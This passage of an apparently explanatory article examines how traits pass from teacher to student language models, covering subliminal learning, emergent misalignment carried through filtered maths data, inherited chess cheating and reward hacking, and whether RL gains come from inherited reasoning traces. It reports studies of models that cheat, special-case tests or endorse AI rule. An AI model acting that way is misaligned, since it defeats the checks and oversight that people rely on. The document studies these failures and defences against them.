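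GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but its RL may still have included the faulty reward for it, because training began before OpenAI identified the problem. GPT-5.5 could then have developed the goblin habit afresh, as GPT-5.4 presumably did, even if its SFT data contained no goblins. The reward and the SFT data may also both have contributed. OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's RL used the Nerdy reward, and its investigation doesn't separate the two causes.

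The evidence from the SFT data is also limited. OpenAI reports "many" examples but not the size of the dataset, so the rate could be high or low. It doesn't say how many of the examples a model wrote, and people write about goblins too, especially when discussing games and fantasy novels.

The habit could also have spread through other text. OpenAI crawled web pages for GPT-5.5 until about December 2025, a month after GPT-5.1 came out, and some of those pages may have quoted ChatGPT. OpenAI may also train on conversations from ChatGPT and Codex, depending on users' privacy settings. A search limited to the SFT data would miss any goblins in the web pages or conversations.

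Even a firm answer would apply only to style, because the Nerdy reward scored how a response sounded, not whether its reasoning was correct. If GPT-5.5 did learn its goblin habit from GPT-5.4's text, that would show that a stylistic habit produced by RL can pass between models through training data, but not that reasoning skill can. DeepSeek's Dev3, which matched R1-Zero in mathematics without any RL on its own weights, is much better evidence that reasoning skill can be passed on this way.

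A useless habit is easier to trace through a lineage than a useful one. RL could have produced the excessive rechecking in each of DeepSeek's models separately, because rechecking is useful. Mentioning goblins does not help a model solve problems, so a model is unlikely to start doing it so often unless a reward favors it or the training text contains goblins.

### Separating the two causes

OpenAI could separate the effects of the SFT data and the RL by training four versions of one model from the same base checkpoint:

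| SFT data | RL with the Nerdy reward | RL without the Nerdy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Both possible causes | Inheritance from text only |
| Creature words filtered out | Fresh learning through RL only | Neither |

For a fair comparison, OpenAI would have to replace the filtered examples with other answers to the same prompts instead of deleting them, so that the datasets matched in size and subject matter. It would then count creature words in ordinary answers, without the Nerdy prompt. If, with no Nerdy reward in either version, the one trained on the original data still produced more creature words than the one trained on the filtered data, the SFT data would be enough to pass on the habit.

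The two causes might also strengthen each other. A model that has already learned the word from SFT uses it more often, so the Nerdy reward has more uses to reinforce. In that case, the version with both causes would mention goblins more than the sum of the two separate increases would predict.

The samples would have to be large because the word is rare. If a model mentions goblins once in 1,000 answers, a sample of 10,000 answers contains about 10 mentions, give or take 3. That is too few to reliably distinguish it from a model that mentions them 50% more often. With 100,000 answers, the expected counts are 100 and 150, and the random variation of about 10 to 12 in each is too small to hide the difference.

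Four full training runs of a model as large as GPT-5.5 would be very expensive, and researchers have run controlled tests of this kind of transfer on much smaller models. OpenAI could learn something from GPT-5.5 itself at almost no cost if it kept the checkpoints from before SFT, after SFT and after RL. A jump in creature words during SFT would suggest that the SFT data caused the habit, and a jump during RL would suggest that the reward did. If the words were already common before SFT, it would make sense to examine the pretraining data.

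## Experiments on traits passed on by accident

OpenAI could filter goblins out of its training data because the word is easy to search for. But a student model can also pick up a trait from its teacher's text when the text shows no sign of it. The effect is strongest when the teacher and student started from the same weights, as many of DeepSeek's models did.

### Owls in number sequences

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) first demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*, which later appeared in *Nature*. They gave OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1 nano a system prompt saying that it loved owls and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. A program discarded every answer with anything except numbers and separators in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the model, without the owl prompt, on 10,000 of the remaining answers.

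When asked for its favorite animal, the original model named the owl 12% of the time and the student about 60%. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the prompt showed no such rise, so training on numbers did not by itself cause it. The results were similar for other animals, and for computer code in place of numbers. When the researchers put the number sequences in a model's prompt instead of training on them, no preference appeared, so the sequences evidently don't contain a message that a model can just read.

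Schrodi and colleagues later traced much of the effect to "divergence tokens", which are tokens that a teacher with a different bias would have written differently. They make up about 5–8% of the training data, according to the forum post *Subliminal Learning, the Lottery-Ticket Hypothesis, and Mode Connectivity*. Leaving them out of the training loss suppresses the effect.

### Correct mathematics from a misaligned teacher

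Cloud and colleagues also tested a harmful trait that came from training instead of a prompt. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to write insecure code. Such narrow training can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model behaves badly in areas far outside programming and may even endorse extremist politics or rule by AI.

The misaligned model then solved school mathematics problems, writing out its reasoning before each answer. The researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer and used another model to filter out any whose reasoning looked misaligned. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 on the remaining solutions.

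The student gave misaligned answers to open questions unrelated to mathematics, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Students of two control teachers, the unmodified GPT-4.1 and a version fine-tuned on secure code, did not. In a parallel experiment with number sequences, the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave misaligned answers nearly 10% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model and less than 1% for the controls.

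The mathematics experiment closely resembles the rejection sampling that DeepSeek and Qwen use to make fine-tuning data. Two teachers can both solve a problem correctly but differ in how often they choose one wording over another. SFT teaches the student those frequencies along with the mathematics, and checking the answers does not remove the differences.

The experiment is more extreme than normal practice in other ways. The researchers deliberately made the teacher misaligned, trained the student only on the teacher's text, and did not train it further. A developer would mix in other data and usually run RL afterwards.

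Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested the same idea with open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They made each teacher misaligned by training it on harmful answers in one narrow area, such as medical advice, then used it to train a student from the same starting weights on harmless prompts. The misalignment passed to the student through SFT, and more strongly through on-policy distillation, even though the teacher wrote none of the text in that method.

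They then kept the teacher fixed and varied the data, for instance by using mathematics problems as prompts. The data affected how much misalignment the student acquired, while the teacher determined the kinds of task in which it appeared most. Developers of models that learned by on-policy distillation, such as DeepSeek-V4 and the smaller Qwen3 models, would therefore have to test the teachers as well as inspect the text.

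### Why shared starting weights matter

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain these results. Suppose the teacher and student start from the same weights θ₀, and one small training step changes the teacher's weights by Δ_T. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on a prompt respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs on that prompt change by about J·Δ_T.

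The student now takes one small step towards the teacher's outputs. If the loss is the squared difference between their outputs, gradient descent changes the student's weights by

Δ_S = η · Jᵀ · J · Δ_T

where η is the size of the step. To see whether the student moves in the teacher's direction, take the inner product of the two changes:

Δ_T · Δ_S = η · ‖J·Δ_T‖² ≥ 0

A squared length can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the prompt is about. The usual loss for language models puts an extra matrix between Jᵀ and J, but this doesn't change the sign. Since the teacher's step lowered some loss, such as one for preferring owls, to a first approximation the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged. The loss stays unchanged only if the teacher's training had no effect on its outputs for that prompt.

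A toy model with two weights, a and b, illustrates this. Its answer to a number prompt is a + b, and its liking for owls is a. The teacher starts with both weights at zero. Training it to like owls raises a to 1, which also changes its number answer from 0 to 1. The student also starts with both weights at zero and is trained only to answer 1 to the number prompt. Gradient descent raises both weights equally and stops at a = b = 0.5. The student now has half the teacher's liking for owls, though its training included no questions about animals.

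In a model with different wiring, a liking for owls might depend on a third weight that the number answer doesn't use, so the same training on numbers wouldn't change that liking. In a real network the starting weights determine this wiring, and the theorem doesn't cover a student that starts from different weights.

Later work looked for the mechanism in language models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, and that training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activity in much the same direction. When they cancelled this shift while the teacher was writing, its students acquired almost none of the trait. A preference for an animal also failed to transfer when its direction had no effect on the original model's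 answers, as with raccoons and giraffes. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that adding the same random noise to the weights of teacher and student made the effect stronger. Accidental connections in the weights therefore seem to account for much of the effect.

### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem covers one small step by each model. R1-Zero took 10,400 steps of RL, and J changes over that many steps. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* tested a small network that recognises handwritten digits and found that a weak alignment between the two models' updates lasted through many steps. This is encouraging for the theory, but the network is very different from a language model with 671 billion parameters.

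The theorem also gives only the sign of the effect. A student can move towards its teacher by an amount too small to notice, and other training data can push it back. The proof allows any prompts, but it assumes that the student imitates the teacher's full output on them. Filtering by rejection sampling removes some of the answers, so the student's target is no longer the teacher's own distribution.

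The training method may matter too. Most of these experiments used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small add-on. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect grows and then shrinks as the add-on gets larger, and disappears when all the weights are trained. The effect also depended on the prompt. In one comparison, a student trained with Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when tested with that prompt and in 13% when tested without a system prompt.

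In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer when they trained all the weights, but their model had only 160 million parameters. The claim that the effect needs LoRA is therefore too strong. It is still unknown whether the effect is large enough to matter in a full training run of a frontier model, and developers are best placed to find out.

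### Students with a different base model

Cloud and colleagues found that number sequences from GPT-4.1 models did not pass preferences to a Qwen model. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, found a similar failure when they tried to pass a skill between different models. They fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count letters and had it answer unrelated questions. Training a fresh copy of the same model on those answers raised its accuracy from 27.3% to 44.1%, or to 59.8% when they trained only part of the network. Training on the original model's answers had no such effect. But when they trained NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano on the fine-tuned Qwen model's answers, it scored 9.5%, about the same as before. Direct training on the task raised Nemotron's score to 80.9%, so it was able to learn the skill.

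Some of the effect remains when the teacher and student have different weights. Tang and colleagues trained pairs of small models that differed in their random starting weights, the order or content of their pretraining data, or their architecture. They biased each teacher towards an animal and trained its student on numbers the teacher generated. The table shows how many students had a stronger preference for the animal than every control student, and the typical gain among those students.

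| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same random starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 points |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and data | 37% | 2.5 points |
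| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

A teacher's traits pass to a student more easily when both started from the same random weights, and far more easily when both started from the same fully pretrained model. The largest gains for Pythia often came after training so long that it damaged the student's general language ability, so their absolute sizes may not carry over to real pipelines.

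*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found a similar gap in larger models. A Qwen model that had been told to love cats wrote a million number sequences. A Qwen student trained on them named the cat in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student did so in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers. The paper also cites Draganov and colleagues, who found that traits can pass between model families through ordinary prose, and Shah and colleagues, who found that numbers carry a trait to a different model less readily than prose does. Prose can carry associations that any model has learned from human writing, so the student doesn't need to share the teacher's underlying model.

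On-policy distillation weakens the protection further. When Tang and colleagues used it, transfer was not consistently stronger in same-model pairs. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, which included models from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. The student's text mentioned no animals, but the teacher's probabilities at each position included the animal's name. When the researchers removed 43 animal tokens from the loss in a simplified version of the method, transfer fell sharply, though not to zero when teacher and student were the same model. Much of this influence can therefore be detected in the teacher's probabilities, even though it is hidden in the text.

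### Which of the documented cases meet the condition

| Teacher and student | Same pretrained weights? |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero and Dev1; Dev2 and Dev3 | Yes, V3-Base |
| V3 and R1 | Yes, V3-Base |
| Internal R1 and V3, through the experts | Not known |
| Dev2 and the small Qwen and Llama students | No |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen3 | No |
| V3.2's specialists and V3.2 | Apparently yes |
| DeepSeek's earlier models and V4 | No |
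| R1 or QwQ-32B and the Nemotron and Olmo 3 base models | No |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 | Apparently no |

R1 is the most worrying case, because it shares its base weights with V3 and with the models that wrote nearly all its reasoning data. Some of V3's traits could therefore have reached R1 without being visible in anything V3 wrote. DeepSeek reports no test for this.

V4 is safer in this respect because its base weights are new. A trait could have passed to it through older models' text only if the trait was readable there or was one of the weak exceptions that Tang and colleagues found. But within V4's own training, the specialists and the merged model probably share a base.

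If a skill can pass through unrelated answers, as the letter-counting result suggests, Dev3 may have learned to reason partly from a hidden signal that only V3-Base could pick up. But the small Qwen and Llama students became good at competition mathematics from the same samples, despite having different base weights. Most of the skill must therefore have been in the readable text, though a hidden signal could also have contributed to Dev3.

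Dubiński and colleagues found that undesirable tendencies can be passed on the same way. They steered a Qwen model to cheat at a computer chess task, had it write number sequences, and trained fresh copies to match its probabilities on those sequences. The students cheated, or tried to, in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students of control teachers did so in at most 7.3%. The researchers describe this as proof that such transfer is possible, not as an estimate of how common it is in production.

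### Reward hacking without a single hack in the data

A filter can also fail because it checks the wrong part of the text. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems with test cases, one of which was wrong. The model could pass every test only by writing code that treated the wrong case as an exception, which the researchers counted as a hack.

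They first told the model in a system prompt to pass the tests even if that meant special-casing its solution. Under this prompt it hacked 28% of the time. They sampled ten answers per problem, selected honest ones, and used a language model to remove any remaining hacks. They then read through the results by hand and removed two or three hacks that the language model had missed. The final dataset had 146 honest answers.

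After training on these answers with the system prompt removed, GPT-4o-mini hacked significantly more often on new problems of the same kind than before. After training on honest answers with the usual prompt unchanged, it hacked less often, so the increase came from removing the prompt.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that preceded the honest code. The model mentioned the test cases in half the traces, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was incorrect in 20%. In one trace it considered building a workaround for the wrong test, then decided to write the correct logic first. Trained without the system prompt, the student learned to consider such workarounds without being told to, and it sometimes used one on new problems.

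One reader suggested that the filter might instead have selected problems that are hard to hack. Ten samples per problem make this less likely. Even if the model hacked a problem 80% of the time, it would have an 89% chance of giving at least one honest answer in ten attempts, so the filter would drop few problems.

Other models also picked up part of the effect from the answers. Training on the same answers without the prompt raised GPT-4o's hack rate. It lowered the rates of GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which hacked a lot to begin with, but by less than ordinary training on honest answers did. The effect was strongest in GPT-4o-mini, where a hidden signal may have added to what other models could pick up. Training on the code alone, without the reasoning, would help to separate the two, but Azarbal and colleagues had not tried it. They also say this mechanism is almost certainly not why frontier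 models hack today.

The result is still a reason for caution about rejection sampling, because a trace in which the model considers cheating and then solves the problem properly would probably pass the filters that DeepSeek and Qwen describe. Askin and colleagues cite related work on reward hacking in production training, where removing the episodes with hacks did not remove the misalignment that followed.

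### A censoring teacher that did not pass on censorship

The best evidence on the other side is an experiment by CTGT, an AI company that promotes the resulting models for financial work, reported in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher* (Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla, 2026). The company trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on financial reasoning written by DeepSeek V4 Flash.

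The censorship test used 152 pairs of questions. One question in each pair was sensitive in China, and the other was a close match about somewhere else. For example, one pair asked about the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the Holodomor, the Soviet famine in Ukraine. Four models from different American companies scored each answer from 0 (open) to 100 (censored). Comparing the two scores in each pair separates avoidance of Chinese topics from avoidance of grim topics in general.

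On the 76 most political pairs, V4 Flash scored 45 points higher on the Chinese question. The student it taught scored 1.4 points lower, and the untouched GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.4 points higher, which is not a meaningful difference. The student did get better at financial reasoning, so it acquired a skill from its teacher but not the teacher's strong political bias.

The result fits the rest of the evidence well. Teacher and student had different base models, and financial reasoning gives a model little reason to discuss Tiananmen, so transfer was less likely. The teacher may also have contributed less than it seems, since GPT-OSS-120B improved just as much when CTGT gave it hints about its mistakes and trained it on its own corrected answers. If the student's improvement didn't depend on the teacher's text, the student may have absorbed little else from that text.

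The study therefore supports the limited conclusion that a developer can probably take narrow technical data from a censoring model of another lineage without importing the censorship. A harder test would be to train V4 Flash's own base model on the same financial text. Another would be to include questions about Chinese history and politics in the training data, where the bias would be visible, as it was in the nationalistic passages NVIDIA found in text from its teacher models.

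### Defences

The simplest precaution is to choose a teacher with a different base model from the student's. This takes little effort if a good one is available, and it greatly weakens the transfer of traits through number data. It offers less protection when the data is prose or the method is on-policy distillation.

Rewriting the data is an imperfect safeguard because the model doing the rewriting can add traits of its own. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) tested this by having a model with a favorite animal paraphrase sentences about other subjects, and even sentences that disparaged the animal. Blank and colleagues also report the effect in paraphrased text. When DeepSeek had V3 reword R1-Zero's traces, it may have removed some of R1-Zero's signal, but it also exposed the data to possible traits from V3, which has the same base weights.

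Developers can also look for the signal directly. They could leave divergence tokens out of the loss, but to find those tokens they must compare the teacher with teachers that have other biases, so they need some idea of what to compare. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) aims to describe the effects of subliminal learning in words. If a method of this kind can describe a trait from the dataset alone, developers could use it to screen data before training. Narang and colleagues combine models trained on several datasets for the same task, so that a trait found in only a few of the models rarely shows in the combined output. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) points out that this doesn't stop an individual model from learning the trait.

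None of these methods covers a judge that only gives scores. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (Kim and Choi, 2026), a student trained with GRPO on its own answers still acquired a hidden trait of the model that scored them. The transfer stopped when the researchers removed the difference in scores between a judge with the trait and one without it. The reward was unusual because it was based on the probability the judge assigned to each answer, so the result may not extend to ordinary preference scores. But R1's reward model was trained on V3's judgments, and filtering R1's training text would not have affected that link.

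Later training may be the most practical remedy. Askin and colleagues found that fine-tuning a misaligned model on good answers of almost any kind brought misalignment close to zero, even when the answers covered a different subject from the data that had caused it. A developer can remove a trait this way without knowing how it arose, but has to either notice the trait or happen to include the right sort of examples. Safety training that discourages harmful advice, for example, would probably not affect a model's preference for owls.

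## Tests of whether a base model is free of reasoning-model text

Inherited text can also mislead researchers about what RL does. RL may seem to create a habit that the base model had already learned from reasoning traces, as with Olmo 3 Base. R1-Zero is the standard evidence that RL can produce long reasoning on its own, so the strength of that evidence depends on whether DeepSeek had trained its base model on such traces.

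### What DeepSeek says about V3-Base

DeepSeek says it added no synthetic data to the web pages and e-books used to train V3-Base, though some pages contained many answers from OpenAI's models. It concedes in *DeepSeek-R1* that V3-Base may have learned from those answers indirectly. It also says that all the text in the last phase of pretraining came from web crawls, and that V3-Base had been exposed to "a significant volume of reasoning trace data" because the corpus contained so much mathematics and code. DeepSeek probably means worked solutions in general, including those written by people, but it doesn't say how much of this text a model wrote.

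The OpenAI answers probably didn't come from o1, because V3-Base's stated cutoff of July 2024 is two months before OpenAI released o1. If the cutoff is right, they came from earlier chat models such as GPT-4, which were trained with RL on human preferences but didn't write long reasoning traces before answering.

The question came up again when *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper. Media reports had suggested that OpenAI researchers thought DeepSeek had trained R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that its base model would have taken in any AI-generated text already on the web. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, found the rebuttal as convincing as a publication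 could make it. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, one of the referees, said that he couldn't be 100% sure, but that other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's method worked well enough without OpenAI's examples.

DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so outsiders can't check its account. The replications are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many started from Qwen2.5 base models, some of which had been trained on text from an RL-trained model.

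### A control run on an older model

DeepSeek's supplement reports an experiment on Qwen2-Math-7B, a base model too old to have learned from o1. Alibaba released it in August 2024, a month before o1. DeepSeek trained it with RL for about 10,000 steps and called the result Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.3 | – |
| Qwen2-Math-7B-Instruct | 7.9 | 4.6 |
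| Qwen2-Math-7B-Zero | 22.3 | 18.1 |

DeepSeek concludes that a model can develop advanced reasoning strategies by itself through large-scale RL. The AIME 2025 score is the more useful of the two scores because that competition took place six months after Qwen2-Math-7B came out, so the base model could not have memorised the problems.

The run shows that RL doesn't need a base model trained on o1's output to produce a large gain. It is weaker evidence about reasoning strategies. DeepSeek gives no score for the base model before RL, and no answer lengths or counts of reflective words, so the gain could have come from better calculation or from always finishing with a valid answer. The comparison with the Instruct model doesn't isolate the effect of RL either, since Alibaba had also trained that model with GRPO after SFT.

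Qwen2-Math-7B was also trained on text written by other models. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the model's 700-billion-token mathematical corpus. A chat model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, wrote a large amount of it by refining questions and answers found in existing documents and by making up new ones. This synthetic text may have helped RL to work. DeepSeek's earlier attempt at RL on a 7-billion-parameter model had failed to improve its AIME score.

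For the next generation, Qwen2.5-Math, Alibaba enlarged the corpus to over a trillion tokens, partly with text generated by Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct. That model had been trained with RL, so the Qwen2.5-Math base models, released in the same month as o1, are a documented case of RL influencing a base model through text. The text was probably not much like R1's traces, though, because Alibaba had fine-tuned Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct on samples of at most 4,096 tokens.

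A base model can therefore have learned from an RL-trained model even if its training data contains no long reasoning traces. DeepSeek's control run addresses only the influence of such traces, and it used a model other than V3-Base.

### Self-checking before any RL

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave V3-Base and several smaller base models 500 competition problems and sampled eight answers per problem at each of ten temperatures. To find self-checking, they searched the answers for 15 expressions such as "recheck" and "think again", had GPT-4o-mini judge them as well, and combined the two results.

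Nearly all the base models checked their own work at least sometimes. V3-Base produced lines such as "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again" before any RL. RL therefore didn't introduce self-checking to R1-Zero, but it made self-checking more frequent and increased the average length of a correct answer from 621 characters in V3-Base to 4,965 in R1-Zero.

These findings don't show where V3-Base learned to check itself. People also write "let's try again" when working through problems in forum posts. Llama models often used "think again", and the one in this test, Llama-3.1-8B, came out before o1. One would therefore expect occasional self-checking even from a base model that has never trained on a reasoning model's output.

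Without a template to mark the prompt as a question, the Qwen2.5 models answered every problem, while V3-Base had the lowest answering rate of all the models and often continued the text instead. Liu and colleagues suspect that Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on questions joined directly to their answers.

A poor prompt template for the base model can make RL look more effective than it is. With Qwen's usual template, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 26.5% on five mathematics tests, and RL raised this to 51.4%. But the model scored 38.2% without RL when Liu and colleagues removed the template, so nearly half of the gain could come from overcoming the poor prompt.

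They also question whether longer answers are a sign of better reasoning. The usual form of GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length, so a wrong answer of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that one of 1,000 tokens gets. This encourages long wrong answers. When they removed the division, wrong answers became substantially shorter. The formula DeepSeek published for R1-Zero doesn't include the division, so it isn't clear that R1-Zero had this problem. They also found that on nearly half of the questions they examined, R1-Zero's answers with self-checking were no more accurate than those without it. This doesn't show that the self-checking was useless, because a model may recheck more when an attempt is already going badly.

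### Leaked problems and fresh arithmetic

A base model can also have trained on the test problems. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen model also correctly answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems. On a test published in May 2025, after Qwen2.5's release, it completed none of the problems word for word.

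Memorisation helps to explain why random rewards raised Qwen2.5's scores. Wu and colleagues gave each answer a 50% chance of being rewarded, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B still improved on MATH-500 while Llama did not. They trace the effect to clipping, a rule in GRPO that stops an update from raising or lowering a token's probability by more than 20% of its current value. A token with a probability of 85% would have to reach 102% to hit the upper limit, so only the lower limit applies and random rewards tend to push the token up. A token at 50% can hit both limits, and the effects cancel. Memorised answers consist largely of tokens the model is already confident in, so random rewards make those answers more common.

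To remove memorisation, Wu and colleagues generated random sums of up to 20 steps from whole numbers, fractions, squares and cubes. Exact answers often had many decimals, so instead of a reward of 1 or 0 they gave partial credit for an answer a when the true value was b:

r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / (|b| + 0.000001), 1)

If the true value is 100, an answer of 99.9 earns a reward of about 0.95 and an answer of 90 earns 0.45. Trained with this reward, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily on sums of five and ten steps. Random rewards gave no reliable improvement, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model.

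Wu and colleagues used new sums to test for leaked answers. But the sums could be solved by an existing method, which a model can learn by training on thousands of an earlier model's careful step-by-step solutions. Success on new sums therefore doesn't rule out that the model learned its method from such text.

### Two tokens in place of RL

*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence that inherited traces affect RL experiments. The researchers fixed the first one or two tokens of a base model's answer and let the model write the rest. They call these fixed tokens a cue. They changed no weights and gave no worked examples.

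To find a cue, they listed the 20 openings a model was most likely to use on a set of training problems. They sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems with each opening, then picked the opening whose answers agreed with one another most, without looking at the correct answers. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop and a blank line followed by "Okay". For the base version of Qwen3-14B, it was "Alright" followed by a comma.

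They compared the results with versions of the same base models trained by RL without SFT. Ai2 had trained the Olmo version, and Wang and colleagues trained the Qwen one.

| Test | Olmo-3-7B | With cue | After RL | Qwen3-14B | With cue | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 42.2 | 77.9 | 75.0 | 72.2 | 86.6 | 86.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 45.1 | 85.9 | 60.5 | 84.4 | 94.7 | 94.5 |
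| AMC 23 (competition mathematics) | 30.9 | 59.5 | 66.2 | 46.1 | 72.1 | 71.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 12.0 | 23.3 | 35.2 | 10.1 | 30.0 | 26.6 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 50.2 | 69.8 | 68.5 | 86.3 | 82.6 | 88.7 |

The cue matches or beats RL on most of the mathematics tests. The main exception is AIME, where Olmo gains only about half as much from the cue as from RL. The cue also slightly worsens Qwen's programming performance.

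Longer answers don't account for the effect. Olmo's average answer grew from 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the cue, but some other openings led to answers twice as long as the cue's and scored worse than no cue. When the researchers cut every answer off at the same length, the cue still helped at all limits from 1,000 tokens up. Random tokens in place of the cue helped little or did harm.

RL seems to work largely by making these openings more likely. In runs of 300 steps, the probability of the cue rose from 14% to 65% in Olmo and from 4% to 58% in Qwen. The predictions of the base and RL-trained models differed most in the first two tokens. After that, given the same preceding text, their predictions were mostly similar. Starting with the cue made Olmo as accurate as about 100 steps of ordinary RL did.

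### Why "Okay" works

The cue's effect depends on the training data. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo 3's mid-training mix, many of which came from QwQ-32B and R1. To test whether this matters, Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a 10-billion-token version of the mix and repeated the mid-training from the same checkpoint. When made to start with "Chicken", the resulting model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited mix, which responded to the word by making up a problem about chicken nuggets. Both scores are low partly because these models trained on a tenth as much mid-training data as the released Olmo.

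After the edit, the model still scored 38.3% when prompted with "Okay", even though the word no longer appeared in the mix. "Okay" had already helped before mid-training, so the model must have associated it with reasoning during pretraining, whether from people's writing or from AI text on the web. The researchers broke the association by using "Okay" to introduce questions in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to it with another question, and its score fell to 0.2%.

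In a similar edit, the researchers replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the mix. Telling the model to "Think duck duck goose" then worked about as well as telling it to think step by step.

Olmo's other behavior also changed with the cue. It used checking phrases in 97% of answers that began with "Okay" and 5% of those that began with "To". On unsafe requests, it gave harmful answers 0.2% of the time after the blank line and "Okay", but 42.4% of the time after "Okay" and a comma on the same line.

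These results suggest that when Ai2 ran RL on Olmo 3 Base, much of the improvement came from the model using a way of reasoning it had already learned from other models' traces. The same may be true of Qwen3-14B, but Alibaba's data isn't public. On Llama-3.1-8B, none of the openings tested helped appreciably. Llama predates o1, which fits the idea that cues work only if the model has learned from such traces. But Llama is also much weaker at mathematics, so it may have had little ability for a cue to bring out.

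### What RL adds

The dispute over whether RL gives a model new abilities is partly about the base model. Yue and colleagues found that base models overtook their RL-trained versions in the pass@k results described earlier, and that the base models could already write the solutions the RL-trained models produced. They concluded that the base model limits what RL can achieve.

Later work, including the cue experiments, mostly supports the view that RL makes existing behavior more common, at least in short runs. Wang and colleagues also cite an interpretability study by Venhoff and colleagues (2026), which found that RL affects when a model uses reasoning computations that the base model already has.

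There is also evidence on the other side. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's reward after RL exceeded the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. NVIDIA's longer ProRL run also solved some problems that its starting model did not. In the detailed results of the cue study, Olmo's chance of solving an AIME 2024 problem at least once in 16 attempts was 52% before RL, 57% with the cue and 69% after RL. With only 30 problems, that difference could be chance, and 16 attempts are far fewer than the 256 that Yue and colleagues used in some of their tests.

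Inherited traces can bias this comparison against RL. If a base model was trained on solutions from an earlier RL-trained model, its attempts already include methods that RL found or strengthened in that model. RL on the new model then appears to add nothing, although the methods may have come from RL on the earlier model. Yue and colleagues report the same pattern across several model families, so inheritance is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

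Inherited traces can also make RL seem to create more than it does when researchers watch for a habit to appear during training instead of comparing many attempts. Suppose a base model without inherited traces rechecks its work in one of every 100,000 answers, and a base model with them does so in one of every 100. With the 512 answers per step used to train R1-Zero, the second model has a 99% chance of rechecking at least once in the first step, so RL can start rewarding the habit immediately. At its starting rate, the first model would recheck only about 53 times in R1-Zero's entire run of 10,400 steps. A researcher who didn't know about the traces would credit RL with creating the habit, when RL had only selected something the base model already did.

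Small experiments on Llama show how much the results of RL depend on the starting model. When Liu and colleagues ran RL on Llama-3.2-3B, its average score on five mathematics tests rose only from 3.3% to 6.8%. When they first trained it further on mathematical web text and on questions joined to their answers, the same RL raised its score to 20.7%. The further-trained model had scored 0.1% before RL, so the benefit of the extra text appeared only after RL.

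### Ways to test a base model

**Cutoff dates** are the easiest check. If all of a model's training text predates September 2024, that text can't include o1's output. Outsiders can test a stated cutoff by seeing which dated problems a model completes from memory. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 20% of AIME 2024 problems and none from AIME 2025, which fits its release date. But failing to complete a recent problem doesn't prove a model has seen no recent text. An early cutoff also doesn't rule out synthetic text from the developer's own models, as Qwen2.5-Math shows, or from reasoning models the developer hasn't released.

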